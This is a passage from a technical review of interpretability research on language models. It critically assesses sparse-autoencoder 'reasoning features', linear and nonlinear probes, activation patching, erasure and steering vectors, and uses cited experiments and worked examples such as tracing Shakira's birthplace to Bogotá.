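If a = 1, b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1 and the cue keeps 0.9 of its strength for any k. With 100 directions, a typical coordinate of the spread-out part is about 0.1, and roughly a third of the coordinates exceed the threshold. With 900 directions, the same energy is spread over more coordinates, so a typical one is 0.033 and about 0.3% exceed the threshold. The table gives the bound and the exact value, which follows from a formula in the proof.

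| Directions in the spread-out part | Strength kept by the cue | Bound on recovered energy | Exact recovered energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

A similar result holds for TopK SAEs. If the SAE keeps ten entries and the spread-out part has 900 directions, the code recovers at most about 19% of that part's energy.

The theorem's result depends on how many directions something occupies, not on whether it is wording or reasoning. If a model used one direction to mark that it was checking an earlier step, that direction would behave like v₁ and the SAE would keep it. The claim that reasoning resembles the spread-out part is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that each hidden state combines only a few directions for reasoning behaviours, and prove that an SAE can then recover those directions. The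 theorems don't conflict, but neither shows which assumption fits real models.

The calculation also ignores that a real SAE has a larger dictionary and learns it from data. Real reasoning probably varies more in some directions than in others, since many solutions set up an equation or split a problem into cases, and an SAE could learn a feature for each common pattern. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, so the evidence for their claim has to come from the experiments.

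### Injecting words and rewriting the reasoning

For Ma and colleagues, a genuine reasoning feature must be active on reasoning, stay mostly inactive on text that merely shares its phrases, and survive a paraphrase that keeps the logic. They tested this in three steps:

1. **Rank the features.** They took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from a collection of written reasoning and another 1,000 from general web text, and kept the 100 features with the highest d. They used two reasoning collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions.
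2. **Inject tokens.** For each feature, they found the words and short phrases on which it was most active and inserted a few of them, often just three tokens, into 500 ordinary passages. They tried eight ways of doing this and kept the one with the largest effect. If the activation rose by a d of at least 0.2, they counted the feature as at least weakly driven by tokens.
3. **Search for counterexamples.** They took up to 20 of the remaining features in each configuration and had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detects. The model then wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. A counterexample of the first type had to exceed half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase had to stay below 5% of it. The search ended after three successes of each type or ten rounds.

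They ran 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, reasoning collection or ranking measure. The table covers the 20 that ranked features by d.

| Model | Features with a large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Features with any effect (d ≥ 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
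| Gemma-2-9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

The paper's main result is that injected tokens activate 45% to 90% of the features in the first three models, counting small effects. Even the small effects are unlikely to be due to chance, because with 500 passages in each group, a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero. In eight of the 14 configurations for these models, the injected words shifted activations by more, on average, than the original difference between reasoning and ordinary text. The Gemma-2 features are much less sensitive to single words.

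None of the 248 features that reached the last step in those 14 configurations met the definition, and no feature in the other eight configurations did either. One feature was active when the model explained how it would break a task into separate parts. It was also active on instructions for packing china with each plate wrapped separately.

### Could any feature pass?

Features are more likely to fail under a stricter definition, and Ma and colleagues did not run the same tests on features already known to follow meaning. For example, a feature for Colombia might be active on Bogotá, Medellín and Shakira. Inserting those names into an unrelated passage would activate it, so the injection test would classify it as driven by tokens even though no single word explains it. The test shows that a few words are enough to activate a feature, but this is also true of many features for concepts.

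The paraphrases are a better test, but some of them remove the reasoning along with the wording. One original passage uses the number of stickers Jane has and the number she gives away to conclude that the problem calls for subtraction. Its paraphrase keeps this logic in impersonal sentences, and the feature's failure to activate on it is good evidence that the feature follows the first-person style. But another paraphrase for the same feature only lists uses of machine learning in healthcare. A feature that followed reasoning should also be inactive on that list, so inactivity there would not show that the feature follows wording.

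Whether the opposite type of counterexample is valid depends on what counts as reasoning. The instructions for packing china contain no deduction, but they describe a plan, so a planning feature should activate on them. A useful control would be to give Gemini features for well-understood concepts, or features from a small model trained to carry out known steps, and see how often they pass the same test.

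The results are still strong evidence that a high d doesn't justify calling a feature a reasoning feature. But they don't rule out that SAEs contain information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested one feature at a time, and they acknowledge that this information could be spread over many features or represented nonlinearly.

### Features that improve reasoning

Researchers who defend reasoning features point to what happens when they steer a model with them. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, selected features from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 by their activity around ten words that the model uses when it hesitates or reconsiders. Their score for feature i is

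$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\mathrm{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\mathrm{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\mathrm{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\mathrm{far}}},$$

where the two μ's are the feature's average activations near those words and elsewhere. H is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one, which counts against detectors of a single word. From the 200 highest-scoring features, Galichin and colleagues picked 46 by hand that seemed to follow uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

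They first steered the model with each of the 46 features on MATH-500, a set of math problems. They then chose the nine most helpful features and one that shortened the reasoning, and tested these ten on three benchmarks. The best of the ten raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems. On GPQA-Diamond, the best features raised accuracy from 50% to 54%. The MATH-500 gains of up to 2.2 points are harder to trust because they used the same benchmark to help choose the features.

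Ma and colleagues offer an explanation for such gains that doesn't require a reasoning feature. Strengthening a feature for "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then go back and check its work. They cite earlier findings that changing which tokens a model writes, or how many, can raise benchmark scores. The explanation fits the steered features that lengthened the reasoning, but it fits less well with the feature behind the best AIME result, which slightly shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks.

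When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with its three highest-ranked features, they found no improvement. GPQA-Diamond accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%, and AIME accuracy fell from 26.7% to as low as 10.0%. They call these changes minimal in the abstract, which understates the drops. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so the steering that produced 13.6% probably disrupted the model's output in general. These results don't refute Galichin and colleagues, who steered a different model with features they had screened for helpfulness. Ma and colleagues also ran their injection and counterexample tests on Galichin and colleagues' SAE, but they chose the features by d, so they may not have tested the 46.

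Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in SAEs trained on other combinations of model and text. They found none in the base model on ordinary text, 4% in the base model on reasoning text, and 51% to 60% in the reasoning model on reasoning text. If the features only detected words in the input, more should have appeared when the base model processed the same words. But fine-tuning also trained the model to write those words, so the features could reflect learned wording.

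Researchers can avoid the contrast between texts by training an SAE only on reasoning, so that its features have to separate one sort of sentence from another. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, training very small SAEs, with 5 to 50 features, on hidden states averaged over each sentence of a model's reasoning. In one test with 15 features, 93% recurred when the researchers changed the random seed, compared with 30% in the large SAEs that Paulo and Belrose studied.

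They then trained a vector for each category of sentence to steer a base model, which had not been trained in long reasoning. A reasoning model ran alongside the base model as it generated its answer. Wherever the two predicted different next tokens, the SAE identified the category and the matching vector steered the base model. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap to reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap to models trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

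There are too few vectors to have given the base model the answers, so the categories must capture something useful about the reasoning. But the researchers trained the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token, so they may work by prompting typical words at the right moments. The timing also came from the reasoning model. A feature can therefore be useful for steering whether it represents a reasoning step or the phrase that usually starts one.

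### The same confound in linear probes

Linear probes can just as easily detect the format of a task instead of the reasoning. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means inferring the best explanation). The 250 questions for each type came from a single benchmark. At layer 32, the probes were 100% accurate.

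The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Each benchmark has its own subject matter and layout, and the abductive questions offer two answers while the others offer four. A probe that identified the benchmark would get a perfect score without detecting anything about reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the benchmark's identity, the number of options and the length of the response from the hidden states. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%, and they conclude that format explains the whole separation. But each benchmark corresponds to exactly one type of reasoning, so removing the benchmark also removes the type. All three groups then have nearly the same average hidden state, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use. Accuracy would have fallen in the same way even if the model did represent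 the type of reasoning.

In this design, 100% accuracy is therefore no evidence for separate types of reasoning, but the experiment can't show that they are absent. Steering gives a little more evidence, because directions from one type to another did not clearly beat chance. Five of 20 random directions of the same size worked at least as well. Galichin and colleagues' benchmark table compares steering only with no steering, so a comparison with random directions would be useful there too.

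A better design would take each type of reasoning from at least two benchmarks, train the probe on one and test it on the other. A probe that had learned to recognise layouts should then fail. The same split would help with SAE features. When Ma and colleagues ranked features separately on their two reasoning collections, the two top-100 lists for each Gemma-3 model shared only 11 to 32 features.

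### Features for a specific intermediate result

Finding the intermediate result in the Shakira question requires a feature that separates Colombia from Peru. A feature for "the model is recalling a fact it needs for the next step" would not do this, even if it tracked the reasoning perfectly, because it would be equally active for Shakira and for someone born in Peru.

Features for checking or changing approach don't provide this. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, weakening the reflection direction shortened the model's solution and strengthening the direction lengthened it, but the final answer didn't change. The direction affected how the model reasoned, but the numbers in the calculation must have been represented elsewhere.

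Selecting features by how much more active they are in reasoning text than in ordinary text would also discard most features for specific results. Suppose the Colombia feature has an activation of 1 in 2% of reasoning passages and 0 everywhere else. Although it is active only in reasoning passages, its d is 0.2, below the minimum of 0.3 that Ma and colleagues required. Their negative results are therefore weak evidence about features like those for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues found by tracing a particular answer.

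To find a feature for a result, a researcher must compare prompts that lead to different results while keeping the wording fixed. For example, the researcher can ask the same question about many people and look for features that separate those born in Colombia from those born elsewhere. Changing the prompt then tests whether the feature follows the reasoning or its wording.

| Change to the prompt | Expected of a feature for "Colombia" |
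|---|---|
| Replace Shakira with another Colombian | Stays active |
| Replace Shakira with a Peruvian | Becomes inactive |
| Describe Shakira by her songs instead of naming her | Stays active |
| Keep her name but ask for her age | Weakens, if the model works out the country only when needed |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. If the feature stays fully active, the model may retrieve Colombia whenever her name appears. The feature would still represent the country, but its activity would not show that the model had carried out the first step in answering this question.

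Arithmetic allows a cleaner test because many inputs lead to the same result. A feature for the intermediate sum 7 in (3 + 4) × 2 should also be active for (5 + 2) × 2 and (1 + 6) × 2, which have none of the same digits inside the brackets. If the model writes out its working, the researcher has to measure the feature before the 7 appears in the text, because after that a feature that detects the written digit would also pass.

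## Testing whether the model uses what the probe found

A feature can track the reasoning exactly and still have no effect on the answer, because hidden states also contain by-products that no later layer uses. To test whether a model uses Colombia to reach Bogotá, a researcher has to change the country represented in the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

One argument is that this test is unnecessary for information that only a nonlinear probe can read, because information that no linear map can extract never affects the model's behaviour. Every later part of the model begins by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix. Attention does this to form queries, keys and values, an MLP block does it in its first layer, and the output layer does it to score tokens. If so, a researcher interested in behaviour would need only linear probes.

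### Where the linear-access argument holds

The argument nearly works for the final hidden state. Suppose the model has to choose between two moves, A and B. Apart from a normalisation step, the difference between their scores is

$$s_A - s_B = (w_A - w_B)\cdot h_L,$$

where w_A and w_B are the output layer's rows for the two tokens. The model prefers A when the final state h_L lies on one side of a plane. Normalisation mainly divides the state by its length, which does not move it to the other side. A linear probe can therefore read the preferred move, and a change to the state that leaves this one number alone can't alter the preference.

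The argument needs a qualification when there are more than two tokens. Suppose the final state holds the two judgements x₁ and x₂ from the exclusive-or example, and four tokens have the scores x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. A different token scores highest for each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂, so the model outputs one of the first two tokens when the judgements agree and one of the last two when they differ. No linear probe can read whether the judgements agree from the state. The output can still depend on it because picking the highest of four scores is nonlinear, even though each comparison between two tokens is linear.

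The argument fails at a middle layer because a nonlinearity follows the matrix. The next MLP block can combine x₁ and x₂ with two ReLU units, as an MLP probe does, and write the result to a new direction. The MLP blocks in Llama and Qwen models multiply pairs of linear readings, so the output of a single unit can have the same sign as x₁x₂.

The model needs linear access to the pieces of information it combines, but not to their combination. So if a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one at layer 20, it may be detecting what layer 21 is about to compute. Training linear probes on the following layers is an easy way to check this. Jiang (2026) reports a case that fits this pattern in *Refit the Probe*, using small models trained to track how deeply brackets are nested. In the first layer of a Mamba model, which carries a running state through the text instead of using attention, an MLP probe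 beat a linear one by about 6 percentage points. One layer later, a linear probe was right 99.9% of the time.

### Swapping an intermediate result between prompts

The most direct intervention copies a hidden state from one prompt into another. Take these two prompts:

- Base: "The capital of the country where Shakira was born is" (Bogotá).
- Source: "The currency of the country where Mario Vargas Llosa was born is" (the sol, since he was born in Peru).

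The researcher runs the source prompt and saves the hidden state at one layer and token, for example at "born". The researcher then runs the base prompt, replaces its state at the same layer and token with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the saved state encodes Peru and the later layers use it, the model should answer "Lima", which is not the answer to either prompt on its own. If both prompts had asked for a capital, the saved state could also have produced "Lima" by carrying over the source prompt's finished answer.

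| Answer after the patch | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Lima | The state carried Peru, or something that leads to Peru, and later layers used it |
| Sol | The state also carried the requested relation or the finished answer |
| Bogotá | The model took the country from another token or layer, or did not use it |
| Something unrelated | The patch disrupted the model |

The model could also answer "Lima" if the patched state carried the person and later layers looked up the country. The researcher can test this by patching the same source state into a question about the year of Shakira's birth. If the answer changes from 1977 to 1936, the year Vargas Llosa was born, the patch carried more than his country.

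A narrower intervention swaps only the part of the state that encodes the country. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that a probe found for countries, the new state is

$$h' = h^{\mathrm{base}} + UU^{\top}(h^{\mathrm{source}} - h^{\mathrm{base}}).$$

Everything outside those directions stays as it was in the base prompt. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of prompt pairs for which the model's new answer matches the prediction.

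Testing the same swap on several questions makes an accidental success much less likely. Replacing Colombia with Peru should change the capital to Lima, the currency to the sol and the international dialling code to 51. A change that only pushes the model towards the word "Lima" would fail on the other two questions.

An unchanged answer after patching is weaker evidence than a changed one, because the model may hold a second copy of the country elsewhere or have a direct path from the name to the capital, like the one from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Patching several tokens or layers at once can rule out the second copy.

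### Erasing a direction

Erasure asks whether the model can do without the information. Given the unit direction w of a linear probe, the researcher removes the state's component along it:

$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w.$$

If the model relies on the information the probe found, removing the probe's direction should make its answers worse. This prediction is less specific than the one for a swap, because any damage to the state can make answers worse. A more basic problem is that removing the direction usually doesn't remove the information.

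Jiang trained 60 small models of five designs on three tasks: tracking whether a binary string contains an odd number of ones, combining permutations of three objects, and counting bracket depth. Jiang then removed a probe's direction from the models' internal states and trained a new probe on the altered states. In 58 of the 60 models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

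Suppose a model's state stores a target y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if its later layers read the first copy, but doesn't change if they read the second. Since y is still available in both cases, neither result shows whether the model needs it.

A better test uses iterative nullspace projection. The researcher removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what is left, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then deletes all these directions while the model runs and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. The table shows some of Jiang's results as the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model lost.

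| Task and model | Directions removed | Accuracy of a new probe (chance) | Loss | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 (0.17) | 98% | 2% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 93% | 59% |

Removing a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations, which would have suggested that the models hardly used what the probes read. The hidden states have only 128 entries, so removing any 100 directions does a lot of harm, as the random comparison in the last row shows. The contrast with random directions is much clearer when 32 are removed, at 83% against 4%.

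One Mamba model is hard to reconcile with the linear-access argument. After Jiang removed 23 directions from its last layer, a new linear probe predicted parity no better than chance, but the model still solved the task. This should be nearly impossible if only a normalisation step and a linear output layer follow. The length of the state vector may have carried the answer, since normalisation makes the later scores depend on it, or the probe may have missed a faint direction. The result comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence.

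The best layer for reading a target can be the wrong place to intervene. In two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on bracket depth, probes were most accurate at the last layer, but removing a single direction did the most damage four layers earlier. For Mamba-130M, the average loss was 46% at the earlier layer and 0.7% at the last, although results varied widely between runs.

This form of erasure removes nothing when only an MLP probe can read the target. In the exclusive-or example, the first linear probe is already at chance, so the procedure stops there. The researcher could erase the two ingredients, but that would also disable every other computation that needs them. Jiang notes that an earlier attempt at nonlinear erasure blocked one type of nonlinear probe but not others.

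Jiang's own MLP probes give little reason to expect many such targets in these models. Where linear probes already did well, MLP probes added at most 0.75 points. Jiang also probed models trained to predict only whether the brackets are deeply nested, which doesn't require knowing their types. The probes tried to identify the type of the innermost open bracket, on examples where simple counts and the last few tokens gave no clue. In the third layer of one such transformer, the linear probe was right 56.0% of the time and the MLP probe 52.5%, with chance at 50%. In a transformer trained to predict the bracket type, the figures were 96.1% and 96.9%. The first model probably never tracked the types. But the MLP probe only succeeded where the linear probe did too, so the experiment doesn't show that the MLP probe would have detected a nonlinear code.

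### Editing a state through an MLP probe

An MLP probe has no single direction to swap or remove. A researcher can instead edit the state by gradient steps, as in the first Othello-GPT interventions, until the probe's output is Peru. If the model uses the country, it should then answer "Lima".

An edit can change the probe's output without changing the information that later layers use. In the exclusive-or example, an MLP probe can output "agree" when |x₁ + x₂| is above 1. Starting from (1, 1), gradient steps shrink both entries equally, and at (0.49, 0.49) the probe's output switches to "differ". But the two entries still have the same sign, so a later layer that multiplies them gets a positive product, 0.24, which still indicates agreement. The edit therefore fails even though the model uses the combination.

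A failed gradient edit is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe found. Checking the edited state with a second, separately trained MLP probe catches some edits of this kind. Patching in the state from a real prompt with the desired value is safer, because the model produces that state itself. A successful edit is stronger evidence, provided that the model's answers for the currency and dialling code change along with the capital.

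### Nonlinear maps that fit any algorithm

A researcher who suspects a nonlinear code can also try to swap the country using a nonlinear map. An invertible map φ turns the hidden state into new coordinates, the researcher swaps the coordinates assigned to the country, and the inverse of φ turns the result back into a hidden state. Distributed alignment search, a common method for finding such a map, trains φ so that the model's answers after each swap match those of a proposed algorithm. φ is usually a rotation, which limits the method to linear codes.

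Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit a suitable map exists for any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
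- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions for a language model. The second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in principle when the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models can still produce all their tokens.

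The two-hop example shows roughly why the result holds. Every prompt leaves a distinct hidden state, so φ can identify the prompt from the state. Some hidden state makes the model output "Lima", so the inverse of φ can return that state whenever the swapped coordinates combine the question about Shakira with Peru. The map then contains the whole chain of reasoning, and the network only has to output the answer. An MLP probe can also contain a lookup table, but φ controls what goes back into the model as well.

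The proof shows that a map exists but not that it can be learned from a limited sample, though the experiments suggest that it often can. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names recur. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with Pythia models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can.

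The scores came from held-out examples, so an ordinary test split didn't expose the problem. On Pythia-410M, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% at every stage.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example in which a network receives two pairs of inputs and must say whether the pairs agree, meaning that both match or neither does. Suppose the network stores whether the first pair matches and the final answer, but not whether the second pair matches. If the first pair matches and the answer is "agree", the second pair must also match, and the other cases work out similarly. A one-to-one map can therefore replace the stored answer with the second comparison. Swapping that comparison through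 the map changes the output exactly as it would in a network that computed both comparisons separately.

In this network, the second comparison is the exclusive-or of two stored values, up to a change of sign. A linear probe would miss it, an MLP probe would find it, and the nonlinear intervention would succeed. These results would be consistent with both a network that computes the second comparison and one that never represents it separately.

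The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the maps. If they allow only linear maps, the theorem no longer applies, but they have then assumed that the model's encoding is linear, which is the point in dispute when a linear probe has failed. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and don't claim to resolve it. Geiger and colleagues compare it to an older worry in philosophy that, with a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They argue that the best way to explore which mappings to allow is through generalization and prediction.

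Researchers can take three precautions, though these don't settle the question. They can increase the map's complexity in steps and report the score at each step for both the trained network and a random copy, since only the difference between the two is informative. They can train the map on some people and relations and test it on others. They can also train the map or the probe to read only the country, then freeze it before looking at the model's answers. Unlike in distributed alignment search, a map trained this way can't learn during training which hidden states produce "Lima".

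### Spurious pathways with linear maps

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The neuron records whether the subject is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear intervention can still make it seem that the subject's gender decides whether the verb is "is" or "are".

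Suppose the inert neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and the entry for number is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The state is then (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman". Now swap the component along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2 from the woman's state into the man's:

$$h' = (-2,-1) + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\,u = (0,\,1).$$

The number entry has gone from −1 to +1, so the model writes "are" even though both subjects were singular. Changing the inert neuron alone would have had no effect. The swap used a difference in gender to change the state along the direction for number.

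Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, which requires one direction that separates the inputs and an unrelated one that steers the output. They report finding such features in real models on agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Their definition requires the two directions to be causally independent. They admit that causal independence is hard to define in a deep network, so researchers may disagree about borderline cases.

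A two-hop experiment could go wrong in the same way. One direction might separate Colombians from Peruvians without any later layer using it, while another changes the answer from Bogotá to Lima. A trained swap can combine the two directions. Testing the same swap on a question about currencies would reveal this, because pushing the output towards "Lima" gives the wrong answer there. Comparing the edited state with the two original states also helps. In the example above, the number entry ends at +1 although it was −1 in both prompts. Patching the whole state can't create a value like that. It would copy (2, −1) into the man's prompt, and the model would still write "is".

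### Does a nonlinear gain predict failed steering?

Steering often adds the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of prompts, as in the work on function vectors. This can't work for the exclusive-or, the ring or the parity of digits on a circle, because the two groups have the same average and the difference is zero.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looks at this relationship in language models using a measure called the probe gap. For each layer, Billa trained an MLP to correct the hidden state before the model's own output layer reads it, and compared the accuracy with that of the logit lens, which skips the correction:

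$$\Delta = A_{\mathrm{MLP}} - A_{\mathrm{logit\ lens}}.$$

Billa interprets a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding and expects steering to fail where the gap is large. On Gemma-2-2B, the MLP probe recovered answers to arithmetic, geography and sequence prompts many layers before the logit lens did. At layer 15, the probe's accuracy was above 0.7 on these tasks, while the logit lens scored zero and steering had no effect.

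Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the logit lens's best accuracy predicted how far steering could raise the probability of the target word, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. These main correlations support a narrower claim, because they involve the logit lens's accuracy rather than the gap. They are also strong partly because both measures are near zero for some concepts. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 on the larger ones.

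The gap also doesn't measure the nonlinear gain, because the logit lens is not a trained linear probe. The earlier experiments on function vectors had the same weakness. In Billa's own results, a trained logistic regression classified the concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. On geography prompts at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the tuned lens, which applies a learned linear correction before decoding, raised accuracy from 0.260 to 0.698. Much of what Billa attributes to nonlinear coding was therefore linearly readable, in directions that the output layer doesn't use.

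The study is therefore good evidence that linear readability doesn't guarantee successful steering, but it can't show that a nonlinear gain predicts failure. Testing that would require replacing the logit lens with a trained linear probe and checking whether the remaining gap still predicts which concepts resist steering.

Alignment with the output layer is the wrong test for intermediate results. Steering towards Colombia succeeds if the model answers "Bogotá", whether or not the word "Colombia" becomes more likely. The logit lens could fail to show a representation of the country that the next layers use.

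### Patching states from a chain of thought

Patching can also test what a model's hidden states carry while it writes out its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. They ran each question twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for the answer alone. They saved the hidden state of every reasoning token at three late layers. Then they copied these states, one at a time, over the last token's state in the answer-only prompt and let the model answer.

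They labelled a state "recovering" if the patched model gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. Linear probes could tell the two kinds apart on new questions, with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80.

Next, for each question, they subtracted half the average failed state from the average recovering state, and turned the direct prompt's last state to point in the resulting direction. The table gives average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

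| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Average of failed states | 9% | 16% |
| One direction for the whole task | 46% | 50% |

Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that for most questions a direction exists that leads the model to the right answer with about a tenth of the words. That is true, but they used the correct answers to find the directions. A question with 200 tokens of reasoning gives 200 patches to try at each layer, and the procedure keeps those that produced the right answer. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, it may just collect the states that make the model output "yes". This would also explain why the failed states push accuracy far below that of the direct prompt, and why an average over many questions with different answers has no effect. A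 useful control would label the states by a deliberately wrong answer. If the resulting directions led to that answer just as reliably, the 85% would be weak evidence of what the model had worked out.

Selection is a less convincing explanation for school mathematics problems, where a patch is unlikely to produce the right number by chance. But the steered model still wrote some of its working on these problems. Llama produced an average of 39 tokens per problem, compared with 179 when asked to reason step by step. The patched state may have contained a result, or it may have made the model start calculating. States from late in the written reasoning can also contain numbers the model has already written down.

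To test whether such a state carries an intermediate result, the researcher needs to predict an answer that depends on the result's value. The researcher could use (5 + 6) × 3 as the source and (3 + 4) × 2 as the base, ask for direct answers to both, and copy the state in which a probe reads the first sum from the source into the base. If the model uses that sum, its answer to the base problem should become 11 × 2, or 22. Neither problem gives 22 on its own, and the researcher doesn't have to select states by whether they led to the correct answer.
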